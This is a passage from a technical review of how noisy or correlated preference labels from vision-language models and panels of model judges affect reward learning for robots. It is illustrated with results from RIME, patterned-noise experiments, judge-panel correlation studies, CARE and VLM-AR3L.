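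| PrefVLM and ROVED | 500 or more in the tests | One cheap labeller, plus a costly one for some pairs | Costly labels that are more accurate than the cheap ones |

If all of a robot's labels come from one VLM, RIME and mean absolute error are the easiest methods to add, because they need no new labels or second labeller. But both depend on the VLM being right about most pairs of each type, which can only be checked with labels from another source. Even 100 trusted labels on random pairs would cover about ten pairs with a hidden latch, and the VLM would be wrong on about seven of those.

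## January 2026: errors that depend on what is being compared

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME by flipping labels at random, so an obvious pair was as likely to get a wrong label as a close one. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested it with errors that fell mostly on particular kinds of pairs. In one set of runs, 40% of the labels used to train a robot arm to press a button were wrong, and the arm's average return ranged from 68 to 2,907 depending on which labels were wrong.

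### Patterns of error

Li and colleagues describe a labeller's mistakes with a noise function, $N(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)$, which gives the probability of a wrong label on a particular pair. If $T(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ is the probability that a perfect teacher prefers the first segment, the flawed labeller prefers it with probability

$$T(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\,(1-N) + T(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\,N.$$

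This is the earlier formula for flipped labels, with $N$ in place of the fixed rate $e$. For the hidden latch, $N$ is 0.7 when the camera can't see the latch and 0.05 otherwise.

| Pattern | Pairs that tend to get wrong labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Segments that are nearly alike | Two arms pull the handle in almost the same way, one slightly further |
| Magnitude | Segments that differ greatly in effort or movement | One walker flails its legs, while the other takes small steps |
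| Margin | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores | The model hasn't yet learned that turning the handle matters, so a turning hand and a resting hand score the same |
| Hybrid | Segments that rank high on a mix of margin and one of the other two | Two walkers move alike, and the reward model scores them alike |

The simplest similarity noise gives the labeller a probability $N = \min(1, 1/d^2)$ of being wrong, where $d$ is the distance between the two segments' recorded numbers. The labeller is wrong 1% of the time at a distance of 10, 25% of the time at 2, and always at 1 or less. This is a higher error rate than confusion would produce, since a person who can't tell two clips apart would still be right half the time. A second version uses a neural network to produce short numerical summaries of the segments and measures the distance between those.

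Magnitude noise depends on how much two segments differ in average joint torque, for walkers, or in how far the gripper moved, for arms. If the first segment's value is higher by $\Delta$, the published formula gives $N = (1+\Delta)/(2+\Delta)$, which is 0.67 when $\Delta$ is 1. Swapping the segments changes this to 0.33, although $N$ is supposed to be the same in either order. The average over both orders is always 50%, so the formula alone can't produce an error rate of 10%. The experiments probably flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest differences, which is how Li and colleagues describe this noise when they discuss the results.

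Margin noise has no fixed set of hard pairs, because the reward model's scores change as it learns. Two segments with nearly equal scores can also have very different true returns, especially early in training.

Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted sum of a feature score (weight $\alpha$) and a margin score (weight $1-\alpha$), then flips the labels of the highest-ranked pairs. Similarity hybrids used $\alpha = 0.5$. For magnitude hybrids, Li and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ for each combination of walking or running task and error rate and kept the "optimum", so magnitude hybrids may look harder than a typical mixture would.

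### The same error rate, very different returns

Li and colleagues used six simulated tasks. Three came from the DMControl benchmark and required a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged walker to walk or run. The other three came from Meta-World and required a robot arm to sweep an object into a hole, hammer a nail or press a button. A scripted teacher labelled the pairs by their true returns, and a program then made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong. The label budget ranged from 1,000 labels for the two-legged walker and the cheetah to 80,000 for the hammer task. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs with 30% of labels wrong.

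| Task | Uniform | Similarity | Magnitude | Margin | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Four-legged walker | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 | 156 |
| Sweep | 1,718 | 197 | 3,897 | 1,618 | 385 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 851 | 1,477 | 860 | 821 |
| Button | 2,782 | 1,306 | 3,477 | 865 | 1,124 |

Patterned errors usually did more damage than uniform ones, but not on the two-legged walker. Across all error rates and patterns, patterned errors gave a lower return than uniform errors in 30 of 32 comparisons on the cheetah, 24 of 32 on the four-legged walker, 49 of 60 on the arm tasks, and 11 of 32 on the two-legged walker.

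These comparisons are not fully independent, because every pattern on a task is compared with the same uniform baseline. If the five uniform runs happened to go well, all the patterns would look harmful. The uniform result for sweeping has a standard deviation of 2,078, which is larger than its average.

Magnitude noise was often the easiest pattern, particularly for the arm. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can recognise these errors because they share an obvious feature. Another possible reason is that clips with very different amounts of movement often have very different results. If a label ranks a clip of an arm that barely moves above one of an arm that reaches the button, many other labels will contradict it.

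### Why the filter misses them

RIME drops a label when the reward model gives it a very low probability. Under margin noise, the wrong labels are on pairs that the model scores almost equally, so each has a probability of about 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. RIME's loss limit in the earlier example was between 2.2 and 3.2, so it would keep all of these wrong labels.

As with the hidden latch, the labels the filter does remove are then likely to be correct ones that contradict the model's mistakes, so filtering can be worse than not filtering.

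This may be what happened to the cheetah. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, which has no filter.

| Labels wrong | Margin: RIME | Margin: PEBBLE | Similarity and margin: RIME | Similarity and margin: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 673 | 562 | 672 |
| 20% | 455 | 488 | 508 | 634 |
| 30% | 182 | 322 | 295 | 514 |
| 40% | 2 | 188 | 0 | 280 |

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They tested three such methods: PEBBLE; RUNE, which encourages exploration where the reward is uncertain; and SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on the cheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place in 75% of cases on average, and RIME did worse than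 that only on the cheetah.

RIME also looks better on the published final returns than on those percentages. With patterned errors, it came first in 4 of 28 comparisons on the cheetah, 15 of 28 on the two-legged walker and 20 of 28 on the four-legged one. PEBBLE alone beat it in 30 of those 84 comparisons (36%), and in 4 of 12 with uniform errors (33%). On the arm tasks, PEBBLE won 9 of 48 comparisons with patterned errors. So the filter still usually helped, with the cheetah as the main exception.

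RIME's advantage under uniform noise isn't stable either. With 30% of labels flipped on the two-legged walker, Cheng and colleagues got a return of 741 from RIME and 431 from PEBBLE, while Li and colleagues got 363 from RIME and 535 from PEBBLE. On the four-legged walker, the two groups' results nearly match.

If the pattern of errors is known, leaving out the pairs most likely to be mislabeled can help. For similarity noise on the two-legged walker, Li and colleagues ranked pairs by how alike the segments were and trained RIME only on the most distinct ones. This consistently beat ordinary RIME when they knew the error rate and left out that share of pairs. Keeping only the most distinct half, which doesn't require knowing the rate, helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong.

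### A VLM that was wrong 46% of the time

Li and colleagues also tested real VLM labels from the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 VL. They used two tasks that also appear in RL-VLM-F, balancing a pole (CartPole) and pushing a football into a goal (Soccer), with similar prompts. For each model, they measured the share of wrong labels and trained another agent on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Higher returns are better, so −46 is better than −201.

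| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with VLM labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest VLM's CartPole labels were barely more accurate than chance, yet the agent learned from them. It failed completely when the labels had the same error rate but the errors were equally likely on every pair of images. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the VLM making most of its errors on pairs of similar images, such as two poles leaning at almost the same angle in opposite directions.

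Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are near-ties, and the other 100 each show one upright pole and one fallen pole. If a VLM guesses on the near-ties and is wrong on 10% of the clear pairs, it makes 450 + 10 = 460 mistakes, an error rate of 46%. The guesses on near-ties mostly cancel out, and 90% of the labels on the clear pairs are still right, so the reward model learns a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in favour of the upright pole.

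If errors are uniform at 46%, only 54% of the clear pairs get the right label, which gives a gap of 0.16. A gap that small is hard to learn from so few labels. If the clear pairs come in ten kinds with ten pairs each, wrong labels will outnumber right ones in about 28% of the kinds and tie in another 24%. With the VLM's labels, the chance of a wrong majority in a given kind is about 1 in 7,000.

Near-ties can still matter, which might explain why the two larger models' labels did worse than uniform errors on CartPole. To keep a pole upright, an agent has to correct small tilts. If the 32-billion-parameter model made most of its errors when comparing two nearly upright poles, its labels gave poor guidance where the agent needed precision. Uniform errors left 93% of those labels correct. The difference could also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

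No agent solved Soccer with either kind of label, so that task can't show which kind is less harmful. The VLM also made a more worrying mistake there than misjudging a near-tie. One image in a pair showed the ball already in the goal, but the VLM described the ball as out of view and preferred the other image. Repeating this mistake would teach the arm that scoring is worse than missing.

The CartPole result is good evidence that two sets of labels with the same error rate can train very different agents. Two tasks and one family of models are too few to show that VLM errors are usually this harmless, and Li and colleagues published examples of errors rather than counts by how similar the compared items were. The counts by Wang and colleagues and in *PRIMT*, described earlier, support the idea that VLM errors are more common on similar pairs. In *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 compared videos of robots.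 It was only about 60% accurate on ordinary pairs and left nearly half of them undecided. Choosing pairs that were easier to tell apart raised accuracy by about 20%.

### Do newer models still misread images?

The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than Qwen 2.5 VL, but a large share of their remaining mistakes are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. In about 86% of the sets of four related questions, they answered every question correctly on all four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

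According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. These types of mistake are relevant to robots because a labeller has to judge positions and directions to decide, for example, whether a ball is closer to the goal. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

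Part of the 73% comes from the choice of questions, since 316 of the 544 include an image. Even allowing for this, the rate of visual mistakes per image question was about twice the rate of all other mistakes per text question. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models had got its original version wrong, so models fail more often on this exam than they would on easy questions in general. The exam doesn't test preference labelling, and a robot's images may be easier or harder than the ones it uses.

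In some of these failures, a model answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on another. A majority vote over several tries would correct many of those, but it would not help when the model misses a ball every time.

### What to measure instead of overall accuracy

The next table adds a third labeller to the CartPole example. This labeller is almost perfect on near-ties but usually fails to recognise success, like the VLM that missed the ball. The last column weights each mistake by the difference in true return, assumed to be 0.1 for near-ties and 5 for clear pairs.

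| Labeller | Errors on 900 near-ties | Errors on 100 clear pairs | Overall error rate | Learned gap on clear pairs | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on near-ties | 50% | 10% | 46% | 2.20 | 16% |
| Uniform errors | 46% | 46% | 46% | 0.16 | 46% |
| Misses success | 2% | 70% | 8.8% | −0.85 | 60% |

The third labeller easily has the highest overall accuracy, but it is the only one that teaches the agent to prefer failure. It ranks last when errors are weighted by the difference in true returns. This weighting requires the true returns, which are available in simulation but not for most real robots. It would also give too little weight to near-ties on a task that depends on fine control.

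The harm from a wrong reward also depends on what the agent currently does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified form of language-model training, that a wrong reward has little effect on outputs the model almost never produces. Some errors even help. A model can stall for a long time on a mediocre answer it already produces often, so scoring that answer too low can push it towards a better one. The robotic equivalent might be an arm that keeps resting its hand on the handle because that earns a moderate reward.

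Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that count harmful ranking errors more heavily. In tests on three families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. Their theory covers single answers rather than long sequences of movements, so applying it to robots would require separate tests.

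The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the labels are used. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps a reliable reward for completing the task and uses VLM preferences only to learn a score $\Phi$ for how promising each state is. The agent gets an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

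When the agent's only reward is the learned one, the most useful check is whether the labeller is usually right on each important kind of pair of clips from the current policy. For a door, one kind might compare turning with resting, and another might compare open with nearly open. If a VLM is right on only 30% of one kind, checking it against 20 trusted labels of that kind has a 95% chance of finding more wrong answers than right ones. This takes far fewer labels than checking random pairs, but someone has to suspect the problem first.

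## May 2026: panels of models that make the same mistakes

When a VLM is usually wrong about one kind of clip, other models can outvote it only if most of them get those clips right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine language models from seven companies fail on the same items. Their mistakes overlap so much that the panel is worth only about two independent voters.

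### How many votes is a panel worth?

Write down a 1 for every item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The phi coefficient, $\phi$, is the correlation between two judges' lists. If the judges' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the items, then

$$\phi = \frac{b - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

Phi is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both judges fail on exactly the same items. If each judge is wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items. With $\phi = 0.391$, the average Kohli found on the main dataset, both would be wrong on 17%. When one judge is wrong, the other would also be wrong 57% of the time.

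The share of wrong votes varies from item to item. With $k$ independent judges, its variance is $k$ times smaller than that of a single vote. Correlated votes rise and fall together, so the variance shrinks by a smaller factor, which the statistician Leslie Kish used as the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

For Kohli's panel, this is $9/(1+8\times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. Three of the judges are together worth 1.69 votes on average and five are worth 1.96, so the last four add only 0.22. If new judges were as correlated as the existing ones, an unlimited panel would be worth only $1/0.391 = 2.56$ votes.

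A problem in a small share of the pairs can produce this much correlation. In the earlier example, the camera hides the latch in a tenth of the pairs, which makes $\phi$ 0.37 and nine labellers worth 2.3 independent votes.

### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli tested a panel of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets test inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each inference item has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, is the closest to preference labelling because it asks which of two chatbot answers is better.

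To estimate how much correlated errors hurt the panel, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns as the real ones but erred independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot.

| Dataset | Average $\phi$ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
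| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting on the inference datasets and 7 points short on RewardBench. It did worse than its best judge on every dataset except MNLI, where the difference was too small to matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found the same problem, reporting 84.3% accuracy for the majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model.

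Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on about 99.98%. A robot's reward model that treated unanimous labels as certain could therefore learn from many wrong ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem in fact-checking by checking risky agreements against outside evidence.

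Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared mistakes, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and because RewardBench has fixed correct answers.

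Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because the correct label was the majority choice of the same group.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible labels or adding randomness to the answers didn't make the judges more independent. The panel was still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. When the judges reasoned in writing first, the panel fell to 1.94 votes and 69.2% accuracy. RL-VLM-F and PRIMT both ask for written analysis before a label, so the same effect could matter for robots.

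More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap to independent voting. Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap, but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli's headline figure of at most 11% excludes this last method because its results were so unstable.

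### The same correlation can have different effects

Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. That limits how steady the vote share can be but doesn't limit accuracy. The table compares the hidden latch with a panel that struggles on more pairs but isn't usually wrong about any of them. Both panels have an average $\phi$ of 0.37.

| Where the labellers make mistakes | One labeller | Nine labellers | Very many |
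|---|---|---|---|
| 70% errors on a tenth of pairs, 5% on the rest | 88.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 44% errors on 26% of pairs, none on the rest | 88.6% | 90.8% | 100% |

With nine labellers, the two panels are almost equally accurate. Adding more labellers eventually fixes every mistake in the second panel, but it makes the first panel's mistakes about the latch permanent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. This joint failure rate sets a firmer limit on accuracy, because voting can't produce an answer that no model gave. In Kohli's MNLI test, all nine judges were wrong together 5.1% of the time, so no vote among them could have been more than 94.9% accurate.

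Chen measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same problems. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2%, compared with 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations, so shared failures aren't confined to older models. All 67 failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

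### Panels that beat a single judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its panel, PoLL, combined three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed with people more closely than the much larger GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on three sets of questions with known answers.

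| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. Haiku alone beat it on all three datasets, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was small, and on HotpotQA Haiku beat the panel.

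The two studies are therefore compatible. A panel can beat a large model that is bad at the task, and it usually beats its average member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, while its judges averaged 67.5%. But when one judge is clearly better than the rest, equal votes let the weaker judges overrule it. Identifying that judge requires trusted labels, so a panel is a sensible choice for someone who has none.

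A panel with few effective votes can also beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each used with three prompts, checked facts about products. These 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

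However, the method of checking favoured this panel. In 89% of cases, the panel's majority matched the product's original label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without expert review. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 3%. Unnoticed errors count as correct answers for the panel and as mistakes for any member that disagreed with it.

### Do models from different companies help?

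*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another collection, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. Replacing old labellers with more accurate models should reduce the number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

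Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for preference labels. These have only two possible answers, so two labellers who are both wrong always give the same answer, and the figure would be 100% for every panel. Phi avoids this problem because it depends on how often both labellers are wrong together.

In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had a $\phi$ of about 0.44, while models from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had only 0.16. When Kohli kept just the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than an average group of seven. A model's company is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will add an independent opinion.

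Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that even a real drop in correlation may have little effect on shared mistakes. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation, $\phi$, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, $\phi$ also fell, but the share rose slightly.

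This follows from the formula for $\phi$. If two labellers are each wrong on 20% of pairs, lowering $\phi$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2% of pairs. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving $\phi$ at 0.36 reduces the shared mistakes to 6.8%. A diverse panel of weaker labellers can therefore easily make more shared mistakes than a panel of stronger labellers that are similar to each other.

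### CARE: estimating the shared causes

If all the judges prefer longer answers, a majority vote keeps that bias. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to identify and remove such shared biases without trusted labels. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges.

CARE first inverts the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores. This shows which judges still vary together after accounting for all the others. CARE then splits the result into links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. There are two versions:

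- CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.
- CARE-Tensor uses the links to sort the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are known. From the three-way patterns in their scores, it estimates how each group scores good and bad answers with and without the bias, and then applies Bayes' rule.

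Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models as judges. The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels on five preference datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
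| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting and averaging on all five datasets. Dawid-Skene did about 15 points worse than a majority vote on the two PKU datasets, a failure to be expected when a method treats shared errors as evidence of accuracy. CARE-SVD, another version of CARE, also did worse than a majority vote on three datasets.

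CARE's largest reported reduction in error, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting and comes from a dataset of ratings rather than preferences. Averaging the scores on the same dataset achieves most of that reduction, and CARE improves on averaging by 9%.

Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit as other methods, but didn't test this. These results suggest that some shared errors can be corrected. They don't show whether CARE would beat the best single judge, because the main comparisons are only against other ways of combining scores.

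CARE could also mistake a bias for quality. If every VLM strongly prefers clips in which the robot arm moves more, CARE-SVD may treat movement as the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality when it may not be the strongest one.

### From text judges to robot clips

Querying one model repeatedly averages out its random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Suppose a VLM always misjudges 10% of pairs and answers the rest wrongly one time in six, so that it is wrong 25% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers lowers this to 13%, but no number of repeats can lower it below 10%. The repeated answers have a $\phi$ of 0.33, so however many there are, they are worth at most three independent votes. The ten PrefCLM scorers that Wang, Zhao and colleagues got from GPT-4o may have the same problem.

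The closest available measurement for image judges is in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 VLMs on questions about photographs. On the main dataset, the correlation was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. By Bugaud's formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters across three datasets. Kohli's formula gives about 1.7 for the main dataset.

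A vote weighted by accuracy barely beat the best VLM on that dataset, 86.7% to 86.3%. On another dataset, a method trained on questions with known answers raised the panel's score from 64.0% to 66.5%, while the best VLM scored 64.3%. So even highly correlated image judges can be worth combining if there are trusted answers to train the combination on. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between VLMs with different architectures on college-level questions, so how much their mistakes overlap also depends on the task and the models.

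*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 VLM-based detectors could judge whether robots had completed their tasks. The models tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. On assembly tasks that depended on physical contact, none had a balanced accuracy above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A panel of these models would probably miss many of the same failed insertions.

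The order in which images are shown may also lead models to make the same mistakes. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, small VLMs saw each pair of robot images in both orders, yet at least 80% of their choices on four arm tasks favoured the second image. Researchers can detect this kind of error without trusted labels by using an idea from Gorbett and colleagues. If two VLMs both choose the second image in both orders, they must both be wrong in one of the orders. The number of such pairs is therefore the minimum number of errors the two VLMs share.

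The text and image judges in *PRIMT* receive different evidence, so their errors may overlap less. In the earlier example of two judges who are each right on 75% of pairs, a perfect rule for settling disagreements would reach 94% accuracy if their errors were independent, but only 86% if their errors were correlated at Kohli's $\phi$ of 0.391.

### Measuring the overlap for robots

No published study appears to have measured this correlation for preference labels on robot trajectories. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) comes close by measuring how often VLMs agree about recorded robot attempts, and it uses the two models that agree most. However, high agreement can come from skill or from shared mistakes. Two judges agree on about 84% of pairs if each is independently wrong on 9%, but also if each is wrong on 20% and $\phi$ is 0.5. The study also checked its main trend against measures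 that don't use VLMs, which reduces the risk that shared mistakes produced the trend.

Measuring the correlation itself would be simple in simulation:

1. Draw several hundred pairs of clips from early, middle and late training, and label them using the true reward or an expert.
2. Show every pair to every labeller in both orders, and record each answer as right, wrong or undecided.
3. Calculate $\phi$ for each two labellers on the pairs they both decided. Include repeated queries to one model, different models with the same images, and text judges alongside image judges.
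4. Repeat the calculation separately for near-ties and clear pairs, and count the pairs on which every labeller is wrong.

The last step matters because, as in the CartPole example, the harm from mistakes depends on which pairs they affect.

Kohli's estimates settled after 200 to 300 items. For two labellers who are each wrong 30% of the time, 200 pairs would give $\phi$ a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0. The 200 expert-labelled pairs in *PRIMT* would give a first estimate of $\phi$ for text and image judges on the button task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several VLMs on 100 image pairs per task, so comparing their individual answers could give a first estimate for image judges.

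## 2026: combining comparisons with scores and task rules

Adding judges to a panel helps little if they all look at the same images, answer the same question and make the same mistakes. In 2026, several groups tried combining different kinds of judgement instead. A comparison identifies the better of two attempts but not the size of the difference. A score measures how far an attempt got, but a judge can give similar attempts different scores. A reward written as code is consistent but covers only what its author thought to include.

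### VLM-AR3L: scoring the state and the change

RL-VLM-F turns a VLM's comparisons into one score for each image. *VLM-AR3L* identifies two problems with such scores. They drift as the reward model learns about new states, so the scores for one expert demonstration changed considerably between 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. They also fail on cyclic tasks such as RingWorld, a small test in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If every position has to score higher than the one before it, the starting position has to score higher than itself. Agents trained on these scores didn't learn the task.

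VLM-AR3L therefore trains a second network on the same labels to predict the probability that the first of two images is better. During training, this network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The relative reward is 1 if both predictions favour the current image with a probability above 0.52, −1 if both favour the earlier image, and 0 otherwise. The agent's total reward is the average of the relative reward and the ordinary score, after rescaling to the same range.

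Each half makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose an agent earns only the relative reward and repeatedly opens a drawer steadily over 40 steps, then slams it shut. In each cycle, the drawer is further open than it was 16 steps earlier for 24 steps and less open for 16. The agent earns an average of 0.2 per step, while holding the drawer open earns nothing. If the ordinary score runs from −1 for closed to 1 for open, the combined reward averages 0.1 per step for the cycle and 0.5 for holding the drawer open. However, a consistent mistake by the VLM affects both networks, so the two halves aren't independent.

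To choose a VLM, the developers tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. The second image was better in half of the pairs. In the other half it was worse or no different, and "unsure" counted as correct for those pairs. A model that always answered "unsure" would therefore score 50%.

| Model | Balance a pole | Move a glass of water | Open a drawer | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Average of ten tasks |
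|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 70% | 84% | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66% | 65% | 65% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56% | 62% | 54% | 63% | 90% | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 53% | 73% | 56% | 59% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 50% | 70% | 67% | 64% | 59% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 50% | 50% | 56% | 85% | 68% | 59% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 32% | 50% | 50% | 59% | 41% | 53% |
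| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| CLIP | 67% | 48% | 7% | 50% | 62% | 51% |

Gemma 3 and CLIP have the same average but fail differently. Gemma 3 got exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, probably because it gave the same answer to every pair. CLIP was almost always wrong on the drawer task, which is much worse than guessing. The best model changed with the task, so 100 trusted labels for a specific task can be more useful than a general ranking of models.

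Gemini's figures combine results from two prompts. With the short prompt alone, which is the one listed for training the agents, Gemini was right on 58% of the water pairs and 73% of the football pairs, compared with 70% and 87% in the combined figures. Agents trained on Gemini's labels still succeeded every time on the pole, rope, water and robot-arm tasks, with either VLM-AR3L or RL-VLM-F. The two methods differed only on four tasks in the video game Minecraft.

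| Minecraft task | VLM-AR3L | RL-VLM-F | Detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85% | 53% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 50% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 47% | 67% |
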